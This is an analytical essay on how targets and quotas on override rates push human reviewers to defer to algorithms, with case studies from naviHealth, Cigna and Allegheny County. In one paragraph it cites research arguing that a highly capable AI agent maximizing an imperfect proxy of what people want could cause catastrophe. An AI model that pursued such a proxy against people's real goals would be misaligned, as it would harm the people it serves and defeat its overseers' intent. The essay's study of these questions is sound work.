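A better AI makes half as many errors and leaves reviewers half as many borderline cases to misjudge. If reviewers instead mostly stop making wrong overrides, perhaps after training, the team makes even fewer wrong decisions. If they mostly stop making correct ones, the team makes 80 wrong decisions, up from 50. The AI alone was wrong only 50 times, so the team would have done better without reviewers. In all three situations, the monthly report shows the override rate falling from 8% to 4%, and the manager records a success.

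Even before the target, a fall in the rate could have had any of these explanations. But it was at least some evidence of a better AI, because reviewers had no particular reason to change their behavior until the target gave them one. Suppose half of a company's teams receive a better model this year. Without a target, the rate falls to 4% in 80% of those teams and 10% of the others, so a manager who sees such a fall can be 89% confident that the team has the better model. Now suppose the company orders every team to reach 4%, and 95% of the teams with the better model do so, along with 90% of the rest. The manager's confidence should then drop to 51%, barely above the 50% chance for a team picked at random.

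If every team reports exactly 4%, the rate no longer distinguishes between them. Strathern noticed the same problem with degrees. The company may have spent money collecting a figure that was already in its own instructions.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models this loss mathematically. In the model, people who know how their data will be used manipulate them to get a better result, so the data become less informative as decisions depend on them more strongly. The paper shows that the decision-maker should commit to using the data less than would otherwise seem best. For a manager, that could mean giving the override rate a small weight in performance reviews and keeping that weight small. Without this commitment, the manager would be tempted to rely on the rate more when nobody is manipulating it, because it then looks reliable.

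### When a target keeps its meaning

Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and many targets do some good. The American Interest's *The Costs of Accountability* (2015), though largely critical of performance measurement, accepts that it helps to know which hospitals have the most infections and which airlines are most often on time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms don't make every stand-in measure harmful. The effects depend on the measure, the choices people have and the environment they work in.

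A target is safer when the measure is close to the goal. An infection is itself a harm, so a hospital that really has fewer of them has helped its patients. An override can be judged good or bad only once someone knows whether the recommendation was right. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, treats finding measures closer to the true goal as one of two main problems in designing metrics. Missed errors and wrong overrides would be closer to the goal of human review than the override rate is, though they take more work to measure.

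A target also works better when the people judged by it can improve what it is meant to measure more easily than they can improve the number itself. Reviewers usually can't make the AI more accurate, but they can always lower the override rate by accepting its recommendations. The engineers who build the model can make it more accurate, so a target for its error rate, measured by someone else, would suit them better. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a loosely related result about AI agents. A very capable agent that maximizes an imperfect measure of what people want can cause a catastrophe, but one with sufficiently limited abilities can still improve on the status quo. The parallel with office workers is only suggestive, though a reviewer who has few ways to alter the log is also less able to exploit it.

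El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of pushing a measure too far depends on how likely extreme gaps between the measure and the goal are. Pushing too far is useless in the weak form of the law and harmful in the strong form. Long-tailed gaps, where extreme values are relatively common, favor the harmful outcome. A team that has stopped checking has an extreme gap, since its override rate is close to zero while its missed errors pile up. If a company has even a few such teams, a ranking by lowest override rate will put them at the top.

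*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a "benign" case, in which the goal has a heavier tail than the gap between goal and measure, and pursuing the measure remains useful. A company might be in that position if all its reviewers were equally careful but some of its AI models were excellent and others very bad. The models with the lowest override rates would then mostly be the best ones.

The target should also stay within the range where the rate has followed the AI's accuracy in the company's data, and above the rate that reviewers' own mistakes would produce with a perfect AI. The penalty for missing it should keep k well below B, so that reviewers still override when they are fairly sure the AI is wrong. Past data can't show whether the rate will still follow accuracy once there is a target, because nobody was under pressure when the company collected them. *How Could AI Eliminate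 Humanity?* argues that a stand-in needs validation under the pressures it will guide. A company could do this by setting the target for a few teams first and checking whether their rates still follow the AI's errors.

That check requires an independent count of missed errors. Suppose an auditor re-examined 200 randomly chosen acceptances from the team whose override rate fell from 8% to 4%. The auditor would expect to find about one missed error if the AI had improved, three if reviewers had mostly stopped making wrong overrides, and nine if they had mostly stopped making correct ones. One month's sample might not distinguish the first two cases, but it would usually reveal the third. The auditor should not report to the manager who set the target. Goodhart observed that authorities who set a target often want to show that they have met it, and may tolerate manipulation so they can claim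 success.

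## What did quotas do to reviewers at health insurers?

In 2022 and 2023, staff at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the US health insurer UnitedHealth Group, had a target for how closely patients' stays in nursing homes should match an algorithm's prediction. Casey Ross and Bob Herman revealed the target in a series for the health news site STAT, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces the series. UnitedHealth disputes much of what the former employees said, and a lawsuit about the algorithm has not reached trial. At another insurer, Cigna, doctors signed denials in an average of 1.2 seconds each. Working that fast can suppress overrides even when nobody sets a target for them.

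naviHealth's patients had Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the coverage that older and disabled Americans would otherwise get from the government's Medicare program. The company managed their post-acute care, meaning rehabilitation and nursing after a hospital stay. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of 6 million earlier patients. It then estimates how many days the patient will need and gives a target discharge date. If that date is the recommendation, a staff member who supports a longer stay is overriding it.

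nH Predict addressed a real problem. For decades, nursing homes made money by keeping patients as long as possible, and sometimes billed Medicare for unnecessary care. Most patients also prefer to be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. Several former employees told STAT that the tool helped them understand what a patient was likely to need. They objected to how managers used it after UnitedHealth bought naviHealth for $2.5 billion in May 2020.

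### Did the limit apply to each patient?

A case manager's written goals for 2023 included a variance of "<1% overall" from the predicted length of stay, compared with 3% for 2022. Case managers were nurses and therapists who followed patients through their stays, and the limit applied to all of a case manager's patients together. In STAT's example, if the algorithm allots ten patients 100 days in total, they may stay no more than a combined 101 days.

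naviHealth's spokesperson was right that the company did not apply the 1% to an individual patient's care. A 1% limit on each patient would have let someone with a predicted stay of 17 days stay only about four hours longer. Under the actual target, one patient could stay an extra week as long as others left early. But a case manager could lower the total only by shortening individual stays, so every extension for one patient left fewer days for the others.

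LeadingAge, a group that represents nursing homes, described a patient whom the algorithm expected to leave after 13.2 days, although a doctor had prescribed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. Sixteen days is 1% of 1,600, so if predicted stays averaged 17 days and every other patient left exactly on time, a case manager who approved that extension would need a caseload of about 94 patients to stay within the 1% limit. Under the 3% limit, about 31 patients would have been enough.

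Chance alone could also put a case manager over the limit. Suppose the algorithm is right on average, and each patient leaves exactly when they should. If a case manager has 200 patients a year with a predicted stay of 17 days, and the actual stays have a standard deviation of 8 days, the case manager would exceed the 1% limit in about 38% of years and the 3% limit in about 18%. The company also showed staff their monthly results, which chance affects even more because they cover fewer patients.

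The difference between the two percentages may overstate how much the target tightened. The 2023 document counted "short stays", in which patients quickly go back to the hospital or choose to recover at home, while the 2022 document did not mention them. If naviHealth compared those patients' actual days with their predictions, each short stay could offset extra days used by a case manager's other patients. For example, if a patient with a predicted stay of ten days suddenly deteriorated and returned to the hospital after two, the eight unused days would improve the case manager's figures.

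### How the target reached the decision

UnitedHealth's main defense is that the case managers who had the target did not make the denials. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a "care support tool". According to the company, case managers may approve care but not deny it, and any case that might end in a denial goes to a medical director, a physician who reviews the patient's records individually. The company told the court that it had about 2,000 case managers and 122 medical directors.

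The target still influences decisions under this division of labor. Case managers were the first people who could object to the predicted date. According to STAT, they assembled the medical records, ran the algorithm and decided whether to press for more care or recommend a denial. A case manager worried about the 1% target could stop pressing for more care. The physician would then receive a file with no argument for a longer stay, and might miss an error in the predicted date even when deciding honestly and with no target.

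The physicians' review may also have been weak. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained internally that physicians were cutting off coverage for patients whom the staff had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Two of those patients still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told the staff that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager at naviHealth said the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read every document in a case.

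Those complaints predate the 3% target, so the target cannot explain them. Former staff described broader pressure after the takeover. Managers pushed back when employees tried to extend a stay, and asked whether those who kept trying needed retraining. One training document suggested that when a nurse argued that a patient was unsafe to leave, case managers point out that the projections came from similar patients across the country and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" naviHealth said the script was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

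Some patients will always need more time than the average for their group. Ruth Etzioni, a biostatistician at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Center, told STAT that a patient's condition often changes during a stay in ways nobody can foresee at admission. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, added that the length of past stays partly reflects what patients could afford and whether they had family to help them. A short stay in the database therefore does not prove that the patient had recovered.

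### What happened to staff who missed it

There is much better evidence for the target than for what happened to people who missed it. The target appears in two internal documents, and a naviHealth spokesperson discussed it with STAT without denying that it existed. The spokesperson said it was based on company-wide data and was one of several measures of performance, and that if someone missed it, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons.

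The claims about discipline come from three former case managers, two of them anonymous. The third, an occupational therapist named Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her in the spring of 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target. But she had also missed deadlines for filing documents, which she blamed on her caseload. Her dismissal doesn't show that the company would fire someone for long stays alone, but it could make other case managers afraid to miss the target.

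Staff didn't need to see many dismissals to change their behavior. Lynch and the other two said that the company refused most of their requests to extend a stay, when they dared to make them. A request had a low chance of helping the patient and was fairly certain to harm the person making it. Under the threshold rule for overriding, both would push a reviewer toward accepting the recommendation. Lynch recalled a 78-year-old man who could not yet climb the stairs to his home after knee surgery. Her manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. Lynch thought Medicare's rules didn't seem to support an extension, so the denial may not have been wrong.

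Patients could appeal to outside contractors working for Medicare, which provided an independent check on the company's decisions. Supervisors tried to reduce the number of appeals too. An appeal typically added several days to a stay, and Lynch said her supervisor told her that her patients were appealing too often. Another former case manager described a supervisor's instruction to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that the review could start again. She estimated that almost all of those patients then received another denial. naviHealth said repeated denials had legitimate causes, such as the installation of a ramp whose absence had delayed a discharge, and that in other cases it disagreed with the contractor.

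### What the courts have decided

No court has ruled on whether naviHealth's target led to wrongful denials. The main case is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which patients and their families filed in Minnesota in November 2023. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026), by a critic of the insurance industry, Lokken was 91 and had a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

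The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company set the 1% target to limit employees' discretion and disciplined or dismissed those who deviated. Both allegations rest largely on STAT's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies both in full. It denies whole paragraphs of the complaint, including the claims about motive, so it doesn't show whether the company now disputes that the target existed.

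In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealthcare because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs proceed with claims for breach of contract and of the duty to deal fairly. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, and the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise. A ruling on that question would not necessarily show whether the target made staff less willing to object.

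The target may still matter as evidence. In *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of case managers and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care. The documents must go back to November 2017, before UnitedHealthcare began using nH Predict. Comparing the years before and after could show whether the company punished staff for patients' long stays. Elkins refused to order the release of disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees, and did not rule on whether the algorithm decided coverage.

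In the same order, the court cites an October 2024 report by the staff of a US Senate subcommittee. According to the court's summary, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the former employees' accounts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the target, because UnitedHealthcare changed both the software and the company managing the care, and the documented targets came only in 2022 and 2023.

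*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients and called for the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may change, since in September Elkins extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), asked both sides to propose new dates for other steps. The Georgetown Litigation Tracker lists filings through September 18, 2026 and shows no ruling on a class or on the merits.

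Humana, another insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar suit in Kentucky, *Barrows v. Humana*. The plaintiffs include Susan Hagood, whose family says Humana stopped paying for her nursing-home care after two weeks, while she was still incapacitated. An administrative law judge had already rejected the family's appeal. Humana says only physicians deny coverage, and it contested the suit in its *Answer to Amended Complaint* (2025).

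Regulators have acted on how insurers make coverage decisions more than on the targets they set for staff. Since January 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to base decisions on the individual patient's circumstances. The federal agency that runs Medicare told STAT that an insurer may use an algorithm to help predict a stay, but cannot end coverage on the prediction alone. An insurer could follow that rule in each file and still judge its staff by how closely their patients' total days match the predictions. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* reports that UnitedHealth's naviHealth business was renamed Home & Community Care in 2024.

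### Was the algorithm wrong 90% of the time?

The most widely repeated claim about nH Predict is that it has a 90% error rate. In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, the plaintiffs base this figure on their claim that over 90% of appealed denials were reversed. They make that claim "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but cannot yet prove. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

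These figures would mean that out of 100,000 denials, patients appeal 200 and win 180. Nobody has checked the other 99,800, so based on the reversals alone, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18%, if every unchecked denial was right, to 99.98%, if every one was wrong.

Patients with strong cases are also more likely to appeal. The table shows how much more likely they would have to be for the 180 reversals to fit different error rates, assuming every appeal reaches the right result.

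| Share of denials that are wrong | Wrongly denied patients who appeal | Rightly denied patients who appeal | How many times likelier the wrongly denied are to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 180 of 90,000 | 20 of 10,000 | 1 |
| 50% | 180 of 50,000 | 20 of 50,000 | 9 |
| 10% | 180 of 10,000 | 20 of 90,000 | 81 |
| 1% | 180 of 1,000 | 20 of 99,000 | 891 |

The 90% error rate is correct only if rightly and wrongly denied patients are equally likely to appeal, which is hard to believe. But for only 1% of denials to be wrong, wrongly denied patients would have to be almost 900 times as likely to appeal as rightly denied ones. That is also hard to believe, because many of these patients are very ill, and whether they appeal may depend on having a relative or a lawyer to help. A reversal rate near 90% is therefore a reason to examine a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

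Even a correct error rate for denials would not measure the algorithm's errors, because nH Predict estimates a number of days and a physician then decides whether Medicare's rules cover more care. *The AIgorithm That Said No*, from the American Council on Science and Health, points out that reversals on appeal don't correspond directly to a model's statistical errors. Reversals also leave out every case in which the insurer kept paying, including those where the algorithm predicted too short a stay and a case manager successfully objected.

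The 0.2% figure has a more basic problem. The research cited in the complaint's footnote covers plans that people buy through the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage. In Medicare Advantage, patients filed more than 227,000 fast-track appeals against the ending of rehabilitation services in 2022, according to STAT. If those were 0.2% of all such decisions, insurers would have ended services about 113 million times that year, in a program with roughly 31 million members.

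Better figures strengthen the warning. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the refusals, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. That is at least 307,000 reversals, or nearly 10% of all refusals, not counting any wrong refusals that nobody appealed. These figures cover every insurer and many kinds of treatment, so they can't show how accurate nH Predict is. Some refusals may also have been reasonable until a doctor sent in missing records.

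### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used a system called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours.

Cigna replied that PxDx checks billing codes for common, low-cost procedures so that doctors are paid faster. It said the reviews happen after treatment, so they don't deny anyone care, although a patient may still have to pay the bill. Members who sued Cigna in California allege that its doctors rejected "hundreds or thousands" of claims at a time without the individual review that state law requires, according to The Hospitalist. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* (2025) reports that a federal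 judge let part of that case go ahead. The 90% reversal figure that some accounts attach to Cigna comes from the complaint against UnitedHealth.

An override in PxDx would mean taking a claim out of the batch and paying it. A doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a claim can't read the patient's file, so a low override rate wouldn't be evidence that the denials were right. Cigna may be correct that most of these claims involve simple code mismatches, which a computer can check reliably. In that case the doctor's signature adds very little. But if some of the mismatches have a good medical explanation, the doctor has no time to find it.

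The 1.2-second figure shows that a person can sign off on a decision after very little review. It measures how fast Cigna's doctors worked and does not prove that Cigna required that speed.

### How a speed quota lowers the override rate

A throughput quota requires a reviewer to finish a certain number of cases per hour or day. Overrides usually take longer than acceptances, so the quota discourages them.

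Suppose 10% of recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer who reads the files always notices the errors. Reading a file takes five minutes, and overriding a recommendation takes another ten. Accepting a recommendation without reading the file takes 30 seconds. The reviewer reads as many files as the quota allows and accepts the rest unread.

| Quota (cases per hour) | Share of files read | Override rate | Missed errors per 100 cases |
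|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 0 |
| 20 | 45% | 4.5% | 5.5 |
| 40 | 18% | 1.8% | 8.2 |
| 120 | 0% | 0% | 10 |

When the quota doubles from 10 to 20 cases an hour, the override rate falls by more than half, even though the AI is no better and the reviewer is just as skilled. Nobody has mentioned overrides, so the company could truthfully say that it has never had an override target.

The quota discourages overrides, as an override target would, because each one takes the reviewer an extra ten minutes. It also keeps reviewers from learning which recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who hasn't opened a file knows only that about one recommendation in ten is wrong, which is rarely enough to justify an override. Telling reviewers they are free to disagree would not solve this second problem, because they would still lack the time to find a reason.

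Real reviewers can do better than the table suggests if they can spot risky cases at a glance and read those first. The effect also depends on which action is quicker. The same quota would raise the override rate if reviewers could reject a recommendation with one click but had to justify accepting it in writing.

Case managers at naviHealth had a heavy workload as well as the 1% target. One had 27 patients when STAT visited, and had recently had 40 in a week. The case manager had to gather documents, hold meetings and try to speak with the patient or the family for each one, and said it was impossible to do all of this properly. The presentation that showed staff their results against the 1% target also tracked how many patients they handled per day. Dropping the target would not have reduced the workload, and a case manager with 40 patients would still have had little time to build an argument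 for keeping one of them longer.

naviHealth did loosen one set of restrictions. Until November 2023, frontline staff who reviewed requests for rehabilitation could not approve it for most people who lived permanently in nursing homes, and had to send those cases to a physician. The company then gave staff more discretion, saying that an internal review had found many of the cases didn't need a physician. A current employee told STAT that managers then asked staff to record each approval for such patients in a spreadsheet. A spokesperson said she was unaware of any such instruction. The employee refused to fill it in, objecting that managers could not give staff an open door and then "want to watch everything".

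## Do reviewers override less when the rate is only monitored?

naviHealth's case managers had a written limit. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had none, but some of them suspected that one existed, and said they sometimes went along with the software against their own judgment because of it. It is harder to establish how many decisions this changed. The evidence comes from interviews with the workers, from a software fault that accidentally tested them, and from two older episodes in which the US government tracked how often judges departed from an expected decision.

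### What counts as an override in Allegheny County

The county, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call screener takes the report, looks up the family's records and recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation for some reports. Staff decide whether to investigate the rest, which mostly allege neglect. In August 2016 the county gave staff the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records to score each report from 1 to 20. The score estimates the risk that a court will remove a child from home within two years if the county investigates (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026, *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*).

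Most scores are only information, but the highest ones come with a recommendation. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool flags the report as a "mandatory screen-in" and an investigation becomes the default. Despite its name, the flag doesn't oblige anyone to investigate, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), which calls the agreement rate for flagged reports a "concurrence rate".

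To override a flag and not investigate, staff need a supervisor's approval and must write down the reason. Overriding the tool's low-risk default, which recommends no investigation, is much easier because staff can investigate without special approval.

### The "unspoken line"

Five years after the launch, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). They made two visits within two weeks, in July 2021 according to a companion paper by the same ten researchers. They sat beside the screeners during 32 calls, asked them to think aloud, and interviewed all 13 staff afterward.

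An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory screen-ins. None of the workers who had attended or heard about these meetings knew for sure whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but they felt they had exceeded an unspoken limit in some months. One supervisor said that "someone's watching" to make sure staff assigned most of the high-risk reports for investigation.

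Some call screeners and supervisors said that, as a result, they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own best judgment. In a typical case one of them described, the allegation is minor and nobody sees a safety concern, but the family's history produces a high score. The screener asks, "Do I have to assign this?" The supervisor talks it through with the screener, because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

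In the threshold rule for overriding, such an accusation is part of k, the burden of any override. The workers could only guess the size of that burden from the tone of a meeting, whereas a bank that hears a rumor of a 10% limit at least has a number to stay below. The meetings also covered only one kind of disagreement, overridden flags, so a supervisor who sent investigators to too many harmless families would not have appeared in the figures.

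One call screener told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. While the researchers watched, the same person decided against an investigation, saw a high score and switched to recommending one, saying "I have to recommend it". The score was below the level for a mandatory screen-in, so no default applied and the analytics team would not have counted a disagreement as an override. If the monitoring contributed to this decision, its effect had spread to cases that were not monitored. The screener may also have taken the high score as a reason for concern, or behaved differently with a researcher in the room.

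That one change can't be turned into a rate. Only seven of the 32 calls led to a recommendation made with the tool. The researchers also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in a total of 90 minutes.

Monitoring was one of several things that discouraged overrides. The tool's designers intended the written reason to make people stop and reflect, but workers found it tedious and some suspected that nobody read it. The responses they did get often explained why the score was right. "The input does not feel like a two-way street," one said. Some stopped sending feedback, and workers believed they now disagreed with the tool less than they used to. They attributed this partly to getting used to it and partly to losing hope of improving it.

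Their complaints had some basis. Workers said feuding parents could push up a family's score by repeatedly reporting each other. The tool's first version was designed partly to predict whether someone would report the family again. The county later dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, as its Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). Past reports still count toward the predicted risk of removal.

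Staff also faced pressure in the other direction. The caseworkers who investigate reports don't see the score, and some complained to a supervisor about being sent to families for no clear reason. During the visit, that supervisor declined to investigate a report with a score of 13, partly to spare them the work. One screener estimated that following the tool every time would require at least 50% more caseworkers.

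### A fault that tested the workers

For more than a year after the launch, a fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Database queries returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so the software calculated the risk from incomplete records. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made up to December 2017.

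Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. When they weren't, staff often made a decision closer to the one the correct score would have supported.

| Error on the screen | What correcting it required | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Score too low (displayed as 11–15) | Recommending an investigation | Investigated almost 60%, against about 30% of other reports with the same displayed scores |
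| Mandatory flag shown by mistake | A supervisor's approval to leave the family alone | Overrode 43%, against 34% of all flagged reports |

The first row is strong evidence that staff weren't simply following the displayed score. The county offered services to more than half of the families staff investigated whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that score range. Staff had therefore found real problems that the displayed score understated.

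The result in the second row is weaker. Staff overrode 43% of mistaken flags, compared with 34% of flags in general, so they still went along with more than half of the mistaken ones. These rates correspond to a sensitivity (d′) of only about 0.25, compared with 3.9 for the careful Team A in the earlier example. The comparison is rough because a flag counts as mistaken here only if the software miscalculated it. A correctly calculated flag can still be a bad reason to investigate a family, and a worker who rightly overrides it lowers this d′.

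*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a later paper by the same researchers (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova), repeated the analysis with more careful statistics, allowing for the month, the type of allegation and the individual call worker. It again found that staff caught scores that were too low. But it also found a hint that they did not catch mistaken flags. Staff seemed more likely to investigate when such a flag was on the screen, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. Neither result met the study's standard for statistical significance, and there were only 41 such cases. A percentage based on so few cases can easily be off by 15 points in either direction.

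### How both findings can be true

The fault mostly provided evidence about overrides that nobody discouraged. A worker who distrusted a low score could recommend an investigation without asking permission, and nobody counted those cases at a monthly meeting. The workers interviewed in 2021 felt pressure over decisions not to investigate flagged families. The fault provides only weak evidence about those decisions, and the later analysis points slightly toward deference.

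Pressure can also reduce overrides of mistaken flags even when staff still override many of them. Suppose staff would override 60% of mistaken flags and 45% of sound ones without pressure, but only 43% and 33% with it. A researcher who saw only the lower figures would correctly conclude that staff could tell mistaken flags from sound ones. But the pressure would also cause 17 more unnecessary investigations per 100 mistaken flags. De-Arteaga and colleagues had no group of workers who used the tool without the approval rule, so their data can't show whether the rule reduced overrides of mistaken flags.

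The two studies also cover different years. The data on the fault end in 2017, and the interviews took place in 2021. Kawakami and colleagues don't say when the monthly meetings began. Many of the earlier workers had learned to judge reports before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would be as good at catching errors.

### Did the override rate fall?

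Introducing the tool did change decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that before August 2016, staff declined to investigate 42% of the reports that a correctly working tool would have flagged. Afterward they declined 29%. That 13-point fall came from everything the county introduced at once, including the score, the default and the approval rule. Some of it must reflect workers learning something useful from the score rather than giving in to pressure to follow it.

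The figures are much less clear for the period when workers felt watched. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that supervisors overrode the flag for 21% of flagged children between August 2016 and May 2018. This is lower than the 34% that De-Arteaga and colleagues found, but the two periods overlap almost completely, so the difference doesn't show a drop over time. Cheng and colleagues also counted children rather than reports and used corrected scores, while the 34% covers the flags that staff actually saw. Neither figure extends to 2021.

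Allegheny County introduced a new version of the tool in November 2018. According to its Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), staff then became substantially more likely to investigate children whom the tool classed as high risk. But among the children they investigated, the share the county accepted for services fell by 8 percentage points.

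A change in overriding can't explain all of the fall, because the share also fell among reports of abuse that the law required the county to investigate, where staff had no choice. The overall pattern is consistent with staff accepting flags that they would once have overridden, but the county also changed other policies at the same time.

Staff turnover could also lower the override rate without anyone changing their behavior. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced Allegheny workers followed the score more closely than senior colleagues who had done the job before the tool arrived. If senior workers override 40% of flags and newer ones 20%, a drop in the senior workers' share of flagged reports from three-quarters to one-quarter would lower the office's rate from 35% to 25%. Neither the analytics team nor the monthly meetings would have caused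 that change.

Fewer overrides are not necessarily bad for children. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied almost 80,000 reports from 2010 to 2019 in which staff had discretion. After the tool was introduced, staff missed fewer children whom courts soon removed from home, mainly among the high-risk reports where investigation was the default. They also investigated fewer families in which no removal followed, mainly among lower-scoring reports. Both improvements held for Black and White children, and the gap between the two groups' investigation rates narrowed by about three percentage points. Removals are an imperfect test of who needed an investigation, since they depend partly on what the county does next.

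Overrides were valuable in the same years. Cheng and colleagues calculated that if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more, it would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of White children. With staff making the decisions, the figures were 62% and 53%. The algorithm was better than the workers at predicting the outcomes it was built to predict, but the workers also considered a child's immediate safety, which it was not designed to measure. The staff and the tool together may therefore have made better decisions than either would have alone. Pressure to agree with the tool could reduce what the staff contributed, and a rising concurrence rate would not reveal the loss.

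### What caseworkers say when they see a score

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analyzed transcripts of 41 filmed meetings in which caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, made decisions about 207 reports. The county had randomly assigned some teams to see a risk score and others to work without one. Teams with the score discussed each report and reached a view before looking at the score. They had been taught that no score required a particular action.

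The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a team's decision. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but reconsidered some unexplained cuts after seeing a score of 16. More often, a team that disagreed with the score explained why the algorithm must be wrong, for instance because it gave too much weight to old problems. Scores and decisions were not significantly related across the reports. The share of decisions that scores changed is somewhat higher than two in 207, because some teams saw no score.

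The contrast with Allegheny suggests that showing caseworkers a score does little to suppress disagreement unless something else pressures them to follow it. But the counties differed in several other ways. Douglas County's caseworkers decided in groups, committed to a decision before seeing the score, were still new to the tool, and knew they were being filmed. One team worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision not to investigate "because of the score", which is close to what the Allegheny workers described.

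A transcript can't record someone's silent decision that an argument isn't worth having. An interview can bring out that kind of reason, but people often misjudge what influenced them, as the Allegheny screener apparently did, and someone who resents a tool may exaggerate the pressure to use it. Above all, interviews can't show how often the pressure mattered. Kawakami and colleagues report that "some" of their 13 participants gave in "sometimes", which could mean one flagged report in five or one in 500. To estimate the frequency, the county would have to compare similar flagged reports from before and after the monthly meetings began, or hold the meetings for only some of its staff.

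### When the government singled out generous judges

US officials tracked disagreement rates long before they used AI. When a state agency refuses a claim for Social Security disability benefits, the applicant can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. These judges work for the Social Security Administration but are supposed to decide each case independently. A judge who awards benefits is in effect overriding the refusal. By 1980 judges awarded benefits in more than half of their cases, and some did so far more often than others. That year Congress ordered the agency to start reviewing their decisions, in a provision named after Senator Henry Bellmon of Oklahoma.

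The agency began by having other staff redecide roughly 3,600 cases. The judges had awarded benefits in 64% of them. The agency's Appeals Council, which applied the same standards as the judges, would have awarded benefits in 48%, and reviewers who used the state agencies' standards would have done so in only 13%. The gap between the judges and the Council suggested that judges were making errors or being generous in close cases. The much larger gap between the Council and the reviewers came mostly from a difference in the rules, which pressure on individual judges could not properly fix.

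The agency then singled out judges with high award rates and checked their awards. This made some sense, since refused applicants can appeal but nobody appeals an award. But judges could see that they might escape scrutiny by awarding benefits less often. The agency also did more than monitor their award rates. It gave the judges feedback and counseling, and indicated that it might take further steps if they did not improve.

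The judges' association sued, and in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), a federal district court in Washington found that the agency had been preoccupied with award rates and that judges could reasonably feel pressure to make fewer awards. The court said this had created an "untenable atmosphere of tension and unfairness". It saw no evidence that any judge had consciously given in, but it thought, as a matter of common sense, that the pressure might have affected some close cases, especially those that depended on subjective evidence such as a claimant's pain. It ordered no remedy because the agency had by then stopped selecting individual judges by their award rates.

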